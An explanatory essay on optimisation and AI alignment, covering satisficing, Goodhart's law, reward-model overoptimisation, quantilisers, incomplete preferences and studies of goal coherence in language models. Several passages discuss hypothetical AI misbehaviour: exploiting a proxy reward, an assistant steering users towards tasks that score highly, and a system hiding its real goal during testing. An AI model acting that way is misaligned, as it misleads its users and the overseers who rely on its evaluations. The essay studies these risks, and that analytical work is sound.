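Ben-Haim's own suggestion brings back satisficing. The publisher first decides what return she needs, and then picks the manuscript whose forecast could be furthest wrong without the return falling below that level:

robustness = (forecast − return she needs) ÷ typical size of the error

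If she needs a return of 1, the safer manuscript scores (2 − 1)/1 = 1, and the riskier one scores (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. If she needs anything above 1.5, the riskier one scores higher. So the method doesn't always favour caution. To use it, she still needs to know how large the errors typically are, though not how likely each error is.

### When the target changes the measure

The adviser's mistakes were there before the publisher chose, and choosing only picked out the flattering ones. Goodhart's law describes something worse. It takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart and says, roughly, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. (Some AI researchers use the name for the optimiser's curse as well.)

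A discussion under *When to use quantilization* considers what happens when teachers' pay starts to depend on their pupils' test scores. Before the change, good teachers tend to have higher-scoring classes. The teacher with the highest scores is probably a bit lucky, and a Bayesian correction can allow for that. Once scores affect pay, some teachers drill their pupils on test questions, which raises scores but reduces what the pupils learn. The correction then fails because it assumes the old relationship between scores and learning.

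One commenter suggests paying a fixed bonus to every teacher whose students score above a threshold. Good teachers would be fairly sure of getting it without drilling, so they would have little reason to drill if they care about teaching at all, though weak teachers would still do it. A fixed bonus may well be better than one that keeps growing with the scores, but that depends on teachers caring about something besides money.

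Training puts a similar pressure on language models. Developers often train a network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the pressure increases. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of human judgement, and smaller reward models learned from its verdicts. The researchers then optimised answers against the small models, either by generating many and keeping the one that scored best or by further training. The small models' scores kept rising. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. For the method of keeping the best answer, its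 gain followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original language model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β. Larger reward models reached a higher peak.

True quality could not fall this way in the publisher's example, where doubling the number of manuscripts would always improve the average purchase, although the disappointment would grow too. For true quality to fall, the reward model must misjudge the highest-scoring answers especially badly. The experiment shows that this can happen without anyone trying to deceive the reward model. It can't show how much pressure human judgement would withstand, because the judge was itself a network.

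A common safeguard penalises the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by the same divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that this penalty can fail if huge errors in the reward are much more common than under a bell curve. A model could then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before. They also tested existing reward models and found no sign of such errors, so the problem may not affect those models.

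The divergence is an average, so it can be small even when the probability of one answer changes by a large factor. Suppose training raises the probability of one terrible answer from 10^−18 to 10^−3. The answer is now 10^15 times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.05 bits.

### Choosing at random from the top

MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) summarises the quantiliser, a design proposed by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, that limits how much more likely any single action can become. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximiser that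 can choose only among things the person might do.

When q is 1/1,024, every action the quantiliser takes is in the best 1/1,024 of the trusted distribution. It therefore exerts at least log2(1,024) = 10 bits of optimisation power, measured against that distribution.

Now suppose actions have costs that the utility function leaves out. Write P(a) for the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, Q(a) for its probability under the quantiliser, and c(a) for its hidden cost, which is never negative. Actions outside the top fraction have no chance of selection, and those inside it become 1/q times as likely. So

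Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × Σ P(a)c(a)

The quantiliser's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. At q = 1/1,024, it is at most 1,024 times as high.

MIRI's example of a dangerous maximiser is one that trades on the stock market to make as much money as possible, even if it causes a crash. Suppose a human trader would cause a crash once in ten million decisions. A quantiliser with q = 1/1,024 that copies his range of actions will cause one at most about once in 10,000 decisions, however profitable a crash might be. A maximiser will cause a crash whenever it expects that to make the most money.

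Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on costs can achieve more expected utility. If nobody knows which actions carry hidden costs, the only way to guarantee the limit is to make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The best method within that constraint raises the probability of the actions with the highest expected utility by the full factor of 1/q. *When to use quantilization* points out that a maximiser with a penalty for unusual actions offers no such guarantee, since it also tends to settle on one action, which might carry an unlimited hidden cost.

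A plain satisficer has a different weakness. It may build a maximiser to do its work, because that can be an excellent way to get a satisfactory result. A quantiliser avoids this if its trusted distribution makes such delegation very unlikely. If the trader would hand everything over to a maximiser once in a billion decisions, the quantiliser will do so at most about once in a million.

### When the guarantee is worthless

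The limit on harm isn't useful when the trusted distribution is already risky. If the trader would cause a crash once in 1,000 decisions, multiplying that rate by 1,024 gives a limit of more than one crash per decision. Every action in the top 1/1,024 could therefore cause a crash, and perhaps all of them will if crashes are profitable.

A head who hires teachers at random from the tenth with the best test scores is using a quantiliser with q = 1/10. If one teacher in a hundred gets good scores by drilling pupils for the test, at most one in ten of her appointments will be a driller, on average. If a fifth of all teachers drill, they could fill the whole top tenth. A commenter under *When to use quantilization* warns that all the teachers might exploit the scores as far as they can, in which case nothing limits how misleading the scores are. A safe distribution may stop being safe once people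 start aiming at the measure.

Repeated decisions can also weaken the limit on harm. If the quantiliser makes ten trades in a row, each can be 1,024 times as likely as it would be for the trader, so the whole series can be 1,024^10, or about 10^30, times as likely. If the harm from each trade is separate, the limit still applies to every trade and the repetition adds none. But ten ordinary purchases might together corner the market in some metal, which the trader would almost never do. The quantiliser could instead pick once from a list of complete plans, but then it has only ten bits of optimisation for the whole plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions by treating the unknown harm as a penalty in the reward.

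The proof also doesn't account for hidden benefits. Suppose the trader occasionally notices a fraud and reports it to the regulator. This earns him nothing, so it never ranks in the top 1/1,024 by profit, and the quantiliser never does it. The quantiliser's hidden harm is still within the limit, but the public loses the benefit of those reports, which the limit doesn't count. *When to use quantilization* shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation guarantees that the hidden results are no worse than the trader's.

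A quantiliser is needlessly cautious if hidden losses can never exceed some small amount, because a maximiser then risks only that amount and may gain much more. If nearly all actions have about the same expected utility, copying the trader gives up almost nothing and avoids the extra risk of quantilising. Quantilising makes most sense when fairly common human actions do much better than average and the hidden effects are mostly harmful.

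It also isn't obvious how to build a quantiliser. A commenter on a newsletter post from the research organisation Forethought called training one an open problem. For a single short answer, one could draw 10,240 samples from a trusted model and pick one at random from the best ten, but nobody has a trusted model to sample from for a year of work in the outside world. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* goes further than Taylor and looks for designs with no utility function, on the grounds that people may be unable to write one that leads to acceptable behaviour when a machine maximises it.

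Restraint may also be hard to keep. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents that can rewrite themselves and will accept any option within a small margin, ε, of the best. These agents value each step's reward at only a fraction, γ, of the reward one step earlier, so a serious loss in the distant future looks small enough today to fall within the margin. In the worst case, the loss after t steps is

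ε/γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

Within about 67 steps, an agent with γ = 0.9 and a margin of 0.01 could lose everything it might still have gained. An agent that always picks the option it thinks is best does not get worse in this way, even if its beliefs or utility function are slightly wrong. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that a typical agent may do much better. A quantiliser has some protection, as long as the people it copies would hardly ever rewrite it.

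## When there is no best option or no single quantity

When a house seller accepts a good enough offer, one of the possible offers was still the best, even if she never learns which. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock described a bottle of wine with no best day on which to open it. Ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes off, but EverBetter Wine "continues to get better forever". Pollock asks when we should drink it, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013).

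Suppose the owner will also live for ever, and that after t days the quality of the wine is

100 − 100/(t + 1)

The quality is 50 after one day, 90 after nine and 99 after ninety-nine. On any day, the bottle would be better if she waited until the next. If she opens it only when waiting would bring no improvement, she never opens it, which is worse than drinking it on the first day.

She prefers any later day to any earlier one, and any day at all to never. Nothing is wrong with this ranking. It is complete and transitive, and a utility function represents it. But she can't follow the slogan that rational agents maximise expected utility, because no day has the highest utility.

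### Deciding when something is always better

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a similar case, in which God lets someone choose any finite lifespan. If longer lives are always better but their value approaches a limit, she should name a very large number to get close to that limit. By the same reasoning, the owner of the wine could wait 999 days for a quality of 99.9, since waiting longer could add no more than 0.1. If the value has no limit, she can't follow even this vague advice. Arntzenius and colleagues would then stop asking which choice is rational and only rank the choices, so that asking for two years is better than asking for one.

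This affects the dispute about turning down something better when taking it would require no sacrifice. Schmidtz argued that a seller with two firm offers has no reason to take the smaller one. The owner of the wine, however, can drink it only by settling for less than she could have had, because whichever day she opens it, she could have waited longer without losing anything.

The score in bits doesn't help her choose a day either. Only finitely many days are worse than the one she picks, and infinitely many are better. As we count more days, the share at least as good as hers approaches 1, so her score approaches zero whichever day she picks.

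The choice is even harder if she has to decide afresh every morning. She should wait today if she expects to drink the wine tomorrow, but drink it today if she expects never to drink it otherwise. No plan meets both conditions every day. Suppose she intends to drink on day 100 and, if she somehow doesn't, never to drink at all. On day 101 she would be choosing between a drink and nothing, so she would drink. If she foresees this on day 100, she will wait. She could avoid the problem by giving the bottle to a friend with orders to pour it on day 1,000.

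Arntzenius and colleagues show how much can depend on being able to bind oneself. Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve wants above all to stay in the Garden of Eden, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. She can stay if she takes a finite number of pieces, but she will be expelled if she takes infinitely many. Satan points out that she does better to take the first piece whatever she does about the others, because one piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

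If Eve chooses all her pieces at once, Satan's argument fails. Taking a million pieces is better than taking every piece, although any piece she leaves would have been worth adding. This can't happen when there are finitely many options. If one pair of trousers goes best with every combination of shirt and shoes in a wardrobe, the best outfit must include those trousers. With infinitely many outfits, there may be no best one.

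Suppose that Eve decides one piece at a time, cannot bind herself, and is sure that no decision affects the later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. In their view, she loses her place because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational. They reject the objection that the whole series of choices is irrational even if each choice is rational, because people face decisions one at a time and calling the series irrational would give Eve no reason to refuse any particular piece. On this view, Eve reasons correctly at every step and predictably does badly, like Rachel, who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

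Any commitment would also have to be almost perfectly reliable. If Eve resolves to stop but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece anyway, she is practically certain to take infinitely many. The same unreliability would help the owner of the wine, who would eventually open the bottle by mistake.

### Two careers and £500

The owner of the wine can at least compare any two days. Other choices are hard because the options are good in such different ways that a person cannot rank them.

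A graduate can join an orchestra or train as a barrister. She has thought hard about both careers and prefers neither. The orchestra then offers her another £500 a year. She prefers this to the orchestra's first offer, but she still doesn't prefer it to the law. If she had thought the two careers exactly equally good, the £500 would have broken the tie.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Its steps are:

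1. She prefers neither career to the other.
2. She prefers the orchestra with £500 more to the orchestra without it.
3. She does not prefer the orchestra with £500 more to the law.
4. If two options are equally good, anything better than one of them is better than the other.
5. Therefore, the two careers are not equally good for her, and her ranking has a gap.

Gray's *Optimization and Maximization* has a teaching example with the same structure, in which saving a life replaces the law career and two slightly different cash prizes replace the orchestra jobs. The careers make a better example, because many people would rank saving the life first.

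Perhaps the graduate does rank the careers but has not yet worked out the ranking. This would explain her attitude only if she were unsure of her own estimates, like someone halfway through adding up a long column of figures. Uncertainty about how each career would turn out is not enough, because if she maximised expected utility and the careers came out equal, a guaranteed £500 added to either one would make her choose it. Some hard choices may be due to unfinished estimates, and more thought would then settle them. But she might learn all she could about both careers, think it over for a year, and still find that £500 made no difference to her choice.

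Step 4 is also open to doubt. Someone may not be able to taste the difference one grain of sugar makes to her tea, although she can taste the difference a spoonful makes. If we call two cups equally good whenever she can't tell them apart, step 4 is false. This doesn't explain the graduate's case, however, because she notices the £500 when she compares the two orchestra jobs.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. The paper's own example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

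One way to describe such preferences is to give each option a range of utilities instead of a single number. Suppose the law's range is 60–80 and the orchestra's is 55–85, and the graduate prefers one option to another only if both ends of its range are higher. An extra £500 moves the orchestra's range to 56–86. She prefers the orchestra with the raise to the orchestra without it, because both ends are higher, but the bottom of the range is still lower than the law's, so the gap between the orchestra and the law remains. A raise that moved the orchestra's range to 61–91 would close it.

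### The best option and the unbeaten one

The graduate still has to do something. In the terms of Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, her decision is inescapable, since people may have to choose before they have finished judging, or when no amount of judging would produce a ranking. The economist Amartya Sen therefore distinguished two things a chooser might look for:

- a *best* option, which is at least as good as every other available option
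- a *maximal* option, which no other available option beats

Sen calls choosing a best option "optimisation" and choosing a maximal one "maximisation", although most writers use the words interchangeably. Every best option is maximal, but when the graduate chooses among the law, the orchestra, and the orchestra with £500 more, two options are maximal and neither is best. The orchestra at the old salary is worse than the orchestra with the raise, and neither of the remaining options is better than the other.

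If there are finitely many options and the chooser's preferences don't form a cycle, at least one option is maximal, meaning that no other option beats it. Suppose the chooser starts with any option and keeps switching to one that beats it. The chooser can never return to an earlier option, because that would complete a cycle. Since there are only finitely many options, the switching must stop, and it can stop only at a maximal option.

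The traveller with circular preferences among Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam has no maximal option, because for each city there is another she prefers. The owner of the wine has no maximal option either, even though her preferences aren't circular, because for any day she picks there is a better one.

In an old philosophical example, Buridan's ass stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to choose one over the other. Sen's distinction between maximal and best options deals with this case, and also with an ass that cannot rank the bales at all. In both cases the two bales are maximal, because no option is better than either of them. Starving isn't maximal, because eating is better, so the ass should eat from either bale.

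Looking for a maximal option can rule out most of the alternatives. Imagine 1,000 jobs that differ in pay and interest, and a jobseeker who prefers one job to another only if it is better in both respects. If pay and interest vary independently, about seven jobs will be maximal on average. If she also cares about location, the number rises to about 29, and with a fourth quality to about 76. Her preferences still eliminate most of the jobs, but she needs another way to choose among those left.

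Gaps in the ranking also make the score in bits ambiguous. Among the graduate's three options, only law itself is at least as good as law, so choosing it scores log2(3), or about 1.58 bits. If we instead count every option that is not worse than law, all three qualify and the score is zero. The original measure avoids this by assuming a complete ranking.

The act of choosing also matters, Sen argues, because people may care how an outcome comes about and who chooses it. A man may be delighted when his host hands him the last slice of cake but unwilling to take it himself. He would get the same slice either way, so a ranking of who gets which slice leaves out what he cares about.

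### Acting within a practice

Peli Grietzer goes much further in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), arguing that rational people don't have goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't have them either.

The argument begins with the claim that a good human life consists partly of rational activity. A novelist revising a chapter and two friends having an honest talk are choosing what to do for reasons, and doing so is part of what makes their lives good. The value of such activities depends partly on what they lead to, since the novelist is revising to improve her book, not as a ritual. But if their value lay only in what they led to, it would be hard to say where it lay, because honest talk deepens a friendship, and friendship largely consists of things like honest talk.

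Grietzer concludes that the novelist and the friends are trying to take part well in an ongoing "practice", a term he takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A practice includes actions, habits, resources and standards for judging actions. Acting well by those standards usually makes it easier to act well in future.

His main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao lists many qualities of good mathematical work, such as elegance, clarity and rigour, and observes that work with one of these qualities tends to lead to work with others. In Tao's view, the best mathematics builds on earlier results and makes new ones possible. He tentatively suggests that a single notion of good mathematics may underlie all these qualities.

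Grietzer thinks it would be artificial to split this account into a utility function that values elegant proofs and strong theorems, and a theory about which work will lead to more of them. Suppose we find that freedom makes people healthier and helps them live longer. Someone who reasons from goals may then suspect that freedom matters only as a means to health and long life. For Grietzer, the same finding is evidence that freedom is worth caring about for its own sake. Similarly, people defend quantum physics by pointing to its applications without meaning that only the applications matter. Mutual support cannot be sufficient for excellence, though, because corruption also produces more corruption when officials who take bribes promote others who do. Grietzer allows for this, and says only that a tendency to produce more of itself is essential to excellence in a practice, not that this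 tendency defines excellence.

His formula for acting within a practice is "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing good mathematics, and a kind person promotes kindness by being kind. A government that set up secret police to kill opponents of democracy would be promoting democracy undemocratically. If the police got more money for every opponent they reported, they might grow powerful enough to distort the government's aims.

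The restriction can also correct people's mistakes. If a scientist spreads her theory through published research, other scientists may find that it is wrong. If she uses bribery and faked data instead, her error can survive. So even someone who cares only about scientific progress may do better by sticking to scientific methods, unless she already knows which theories are true.

### Whether practices escape optimisation

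In Grietzer's account, people still try to raise a total. He defines this kind of rationality as seeking to "optimize aggregate action-scores", but only through high-scoring actions. For example, a mathematician may consider how her work will affect future mathematics, but she has to affect it by doing mathematics well.

He argues that this restriction normally does little harm, because the most excellent mathematical work is also roughly the work that does most for the future of the subject. An exception would be if a billionaire promised $100 billion for mathematical research on the condition that a leading mathematician do some long division by hand. The long division would be poor mathematics but would do the subject enormous good.

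For virtues such as kindness and honesty, Grietzer describes a rule that allows some trade-offs:

value of an action = f(how virtuous it is) + g(how much virtue to expect from the agent's later actions)

Both f and g have upper limits, and g has the lower one. Suppose f runs from 0 to 10 and g from 0 to 3, and a newspaper editor who values honesty has three options:

| Option | Honesty now (f) | Future honesty (g) | Total |
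|---|---|---|---|
| Print a full correction on the front page | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Print it on page two and spend the day training reporters to check facts | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Invent a scandal to win the money for a large fact-checking department | 1 | 3 | 4 |

She chooses the training, giving up a little honesty today for more later. She would never invent the scandal, because no amount of future honesty can add more than 3 points.

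The editor is still maximising a utility function, but it depends heavily on her own actions, so two histories with the same amount of honesty can have different values if she lied in one of them. Grietzer accepts that expected utility theory can describe this, though he calls the resulting functions unnatural. By "consequentialist" he means an agent that judges a history almost entirely by features other than the agent's own actions, and his editor isn't one. So he has a good case against goals that can be specified separately from the agent's actions, but he has not shown that rational people don't optimise.

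Two features of practices fit badly with an ordering that an observer could write down in advance. Tao thinks mathematicians should keep revising their standards as the subject develops, so the ranking changes as they work. Grietzer thinks totals make sense only within a practice. A philosopher can ask which paper would do more for philosophy as it now stands, but if she asks whether the universe would be better with a million separate copies of ancient Greek philosophy, he thinks any answer would be arbitrary. He therefore leaves such worlds unranked, much like the graduate's careers.

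The restriction also depends on deciding which actions belong to the practice. To do mathematics, a person might buy pens, take a bus to her office or take amphetamines, and an AI might search for papers or turn the Earth into computers. Grietzer accepts that the boundary is unclear and adds "support practices", such as coaching and therapy, with standards of their own. These standards are not enough, since an AI therapist could still help a couple on Mars by taking computing power from people on Earth. He relies on general virtues to rule this out, requiring every practice to proceed kindly, honestly and peacefully. Much of the safety he hopes for therefore depends on those virtues and on the system's understanding of what kindness requires.

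### Turning virtue into effective action

One can fit a utility function to any behaviour after the event, including a virtuous person's choices, but the function may record mistakes as preferences. Suppose a loyal man stays at home because he doesn't realise that his friend is ill. A function fitted to his choices ranks staying at home above visiting. If he becomes more perceptive, he will visit his friend and so score worse on the function that was supposed to represent his values.

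A more practical objection is that virtues may not supply a general way to turn intelligence into effective action. A chess program can use the same search method in every position, but nobody has an equally general method for being a loyal friend. A programmer could write a separate rule for each situation, such as visiting a friend who is ill or keeping a secret. This would avoid the dangers of a single goal, since she could add whatever exceptions she liked, but every new situation would mean more work.

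Defenders of virtue reply that practical wisdom is itself a virtue. A loyal friend uses intelligence to work out what loyalty requires and what her actions will cause. This is true of people, but the reply doesn't include a method for building a machine that does the same. Grietzer's two-part rule does provide a method, and it answers the objection by bringing maximisation back. The machine predicts how virtuous each action and what follows it will be, then chooses the action with the highest total.

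Developers might be able to train a system in this way without defining kindness. Grietzer suggests using a language model to rate how kind or honest each action is, and rewarding high ratings up to a limit. Training would need to make virtue and competence grow together, as when a considerate engineering manager learns better methods without becoming ruthless. Good actions must also provide the means for further good actions. For example, an ambitious actor could become President of the United States and then ask famous directors for parts, or she could start in a small theatre and use each good performance to win a better part. The second route builds skills and contacts that are useful mainly for acting. Grietzer's proposal depends on similar routes existing in most areas of life, which is an empirical claim that his examples illustrate but do not establish. The ratings would also be a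 proxy, so a system might learn to seem kind to the language model without being kind.

Critics also doubt that good character is what we most want from a powerful system. An aviation regulator who was honest and fair but bad at foreseeing crashes would be a poor regulator. But one who cared only about preventing crashes could ground every plane. Each lacks something that a good regulator has, and the examples don't show whether designers should start with aims or character.

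### Preferences as a standard for AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to a family of views they call preferentism. These views hold that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that AI systems should therefore satisfy the preferences of their users, or the combined preferences of everyone they serve.

They reply that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. The graduate's preference for a job depends on whether she finds the work beautiful, useful or dull, and a bare ranking doesn't record any of this. In their model, a person first judges the options by each of her values separately. She then weighs those judgements against one another where she can, though this may leave gaps, and decides.

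They also deny that rationality requires an agent to maximise expected utility, partly because an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid money pumps. Another of their arguments is that acting consistently on a preference can require too much computation. For example, someone might prefer road networks on which a salesman can visit every town without travelling more than a certain distance. To choose consistently, she would have to work out whether each network has such a route, which can take an impractically long time.

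Their most fundamental objection is that expected utility theory provides no standard for judging which preferences are worth having. For example, Jo could satisfy all of its axioms while wanting to commit a murder.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't want to abolish utility functions. When someone plans a trip, she can usually say how much comfort she would give up to save an hour, so a system that only plans trips can safely use one scale. They see a danger when a system adds up its rewards across different tasks:

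U = Σ R(s_t, c_t), summed over every step t

Here s_t is the situation at step t, c_t is the task the user has set, and R is the reward. Suppose an assistant gets 10 points for a correct sum and 4 for a well-drafted contract. It can earn 100 points from a user who asks for ten sums, but only 70 from one who asks for five sums and five contracts. If it maximises the total, it has a reason to steer its user towards arithmetic.

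Following Thornley's work on systems that people can shut down, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the assistant should compare two histories only if the same tasks come up at the same times in both. It would then prefer a good contract to a bad one, but have no preference between a day of sums and a day of contracts. This removes the incentive to steer the user. But neither day is better than the other in Sen's terms, so the assistant also has no reason to avoid steering him. They say it is still unclear how to build such gaps in preference into large systems.

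For assistants that work across many tasks, "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes replacing preference satisfaction with standards that suit the assistant's role and are agreed by the people it affects. These standards would be negotiated, whereas Grietzer expects standards of excellence to develop within a practice. A travel assistant might persuade its user to take whichever holiday is simplest to book. If she ends up preferring that holiday, the assistant has succeeded if its only aim was to satisfy her preferences, but it has failed by the standards of a good travel agent because it didn't help her take the trip she came in for.

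## How coherently current AI systems pursue goals

A travel assistant might make the same mistake repeatedly, such as persuading every user to take the holiday that is simplest to book, or it might respond to identical requests by booking a different unsuitable destination each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of mistake language models make, and how the mix changes with larger models and longer tasks.

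They split a system's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. Suppose two delivery robots are meant to stop one metre from the front door. Robot A stops 30 centimetres too close on average, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Measured in metres, this gives a bias² of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01. Robot B's average stopping point is about 3 centimetres off, with a standard deviation of about 9.5 centimetres, which gives a bias² of 0.001 and a variance of 0.009.

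Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

- robot A: 0.01 ÷ (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.1
- robot B: 0.009 ÷ (0.001 + 0.009) = 0.9

Robot B has nine times the error-incoherence of robot A, even though its total error is a tenth as large and its stops vary slightly less.

The same split works for multiple-choice questions if we write 1 for the option a model picks and 0 for the others. Suppose two models each answer a question with four options 30 times, and each is right 15 times. The first model picks the same wrong option the other 15 times, while the second picks each of the three wrong options five times. Measured by squared distance from the right answer, both have an error of 1. The first has a bias² of 1/2 and an error-incoherence of 0.5. The second has a bias² of 1/3 and an error-incoherence of 0.67, because its mistakes have less in common. (Hägele and colleagues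 mainly used a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gave similar results.)

For programming tasks, they ran automatic tests on the code that a model wrote. If the code passes a particular test in a share p of attempts, then for that test

- error = 1 − p
- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)

Dividing the variance by the error leaves p, so the error-incoherence on a single test equals the pass rate. For several tests, the researchers divided the total variance by the total error. A model that always passes half the tests and always fails the rest therefore scores 0, and one that passes every test half the time scores 0.5.

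### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. These were among the strongest reasoning models in the summer of 2025, when the researchers did the work, but newer models have since overtaken them all.

The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) and questions about AI safety. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they took three answers with each of ten sets of worked examples. Sonnet 4's answer to a question about being disconnected was among the most variable, switching between the two options on almost every attempt.

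When they sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every task and frontier model they measured. Among attempts at the same question, those with more reasoning than the median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although about as many were correct. Setting the models to reason for longer, by contrast, improved their accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

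The effect of model size varied more. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. On the hardest questions, both bias and variance shrank, but bias shrank faster. Errors on these questions also became less consistent with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. Hägele and colleagues summarise the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

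Some of the rise in error-incoherence may come from models becoming more accurate. For example, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a hard question has an error-incoherence of 0. If a larger model gives that answer only half the time and is right the other half, its error-incoherence is 0.5.

Averaging several attempts makes errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If robot B could average nine stops, its variance would fall from 0.009 to 0.001 and its error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. But a robot with one parcel to deliver stops only once, and the researchers point out that many actions can't be undone and tried again.

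### Training a model to imitate an optimiser

The researchers also built a toy system to test whether a model learns the right target before it learns to reach it reliably. They started with an ordinary program that moves downhill to the lowest point of a long, narrow valley, defined by a quadratic function in four dimensions. It took 4,096 small steps from each of 20,000 starting points. They then trained small networks of the kind used in language models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict each step from the current position.

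When each network took 2,048 steps on its own, the larger ones finished closer to the minimum. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow a long path towards it.

Critics replied that the smallest networks got stuck because they reached a stage where they could no longer compute the right step, not because they were aiming at some other point in the valley. This seems correct, and it means that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong goal. The experiment is still evidence about how the two kinds of error shrink in a very simple task, but it is weak evidence about what goals a much more capable system would have.

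### What the score says about goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the AI to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

The two robots show why critics think this conclusion goes too far. Robot B has the higher error-incoherence but is better at getting where it should go. A powerful system that almost never failed could score close to 1 if its few failures were random, while a broken one that gave the same wrong answer to everything would score 0. After such criticism, the researchers revised the paper, renaming the measure from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence".

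A defender can reply that the measure describes the nature of failures, not their number. Failures caused by a stable wrong goal should be similar across attempts, so scattered failures count against that explanation. This is reasonable for failures that appear in the tests. But a system that hid its real goal during testing would give the right answers, and its remaining errors could be ordinary slips.

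Variation can also be deliberate. If a footballer always shoots her penalties to the left, goalkeepers will soon learn to dive that way, so she does better to vary her shots. If we scored her against a single correct direction, much of her "error" would be variance, even if no strategy would have been better.

A separate problem with the finding about longer reasoning is that models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain why their errors scatter more. Comparing attempts at the same question was meant to rule this out. Critics answer that a short argument may make only one or two options look plausible, whereas a long one can support any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was reasoning. As with the two models that were each right 15 times, spreading mistakes over more options raises the score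 without changing the accuracy.

Some critics went further and called the finding trivial, since harder tasks naturally lead to more mistakes. But more mistakes need not mean more incoherence, because mistakes can be systematic, as when everyone falls for the same trick question. In the programming tests, error-incoherence would fall if harder problems simply lowered the pass rate on every test, but the researchers found that it rose as the models took more actions. The pattern therefore needs an explanation, though the experiments don't show that long reasoning makes a model lose track of its goal.

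Hägele and colleagues set out another limit themselves. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = (behaviour's departure from the training objective) + (training objective's departure from what the developers intended)

They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. But if developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may get closer to the objective they actually gave it, until nearly all its remaining error is of the second kind. This is the danger with an over-optimised reward model. If the robot's designers measured the metre from the doormat instead of the door, a better robot would stop closer to a metre from the doormat, which is the wrong place.

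### A language model in a maze

The spread of a system's errors doesn't show what it was trying to do. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model an explicit goal and examined both its moves and its internal activity. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025 and that was already well behind the strongest models when the study appeared.

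The model was given a complete text map of a grid and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The grids were between 7 and 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. Every move was on a shortest route on open floors, but only 67 per cent were in the densest mazes. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, which suggests that the model's moves depended on the position of the goal and not on a bias towards a direction such as right.

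In another set of grids, the model needed a key to get through a locked door. It collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model picked up the key in only 17 per cent of runs. This resembles the causal test of agency, because the model mostly stopped collecting the key once it no longer helped.

The useless key still had some influence on the model. Three quarters of its wrong moves in those grids were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one of them had a key, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs with the key, compared with 76 per cent in matching grids without one. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

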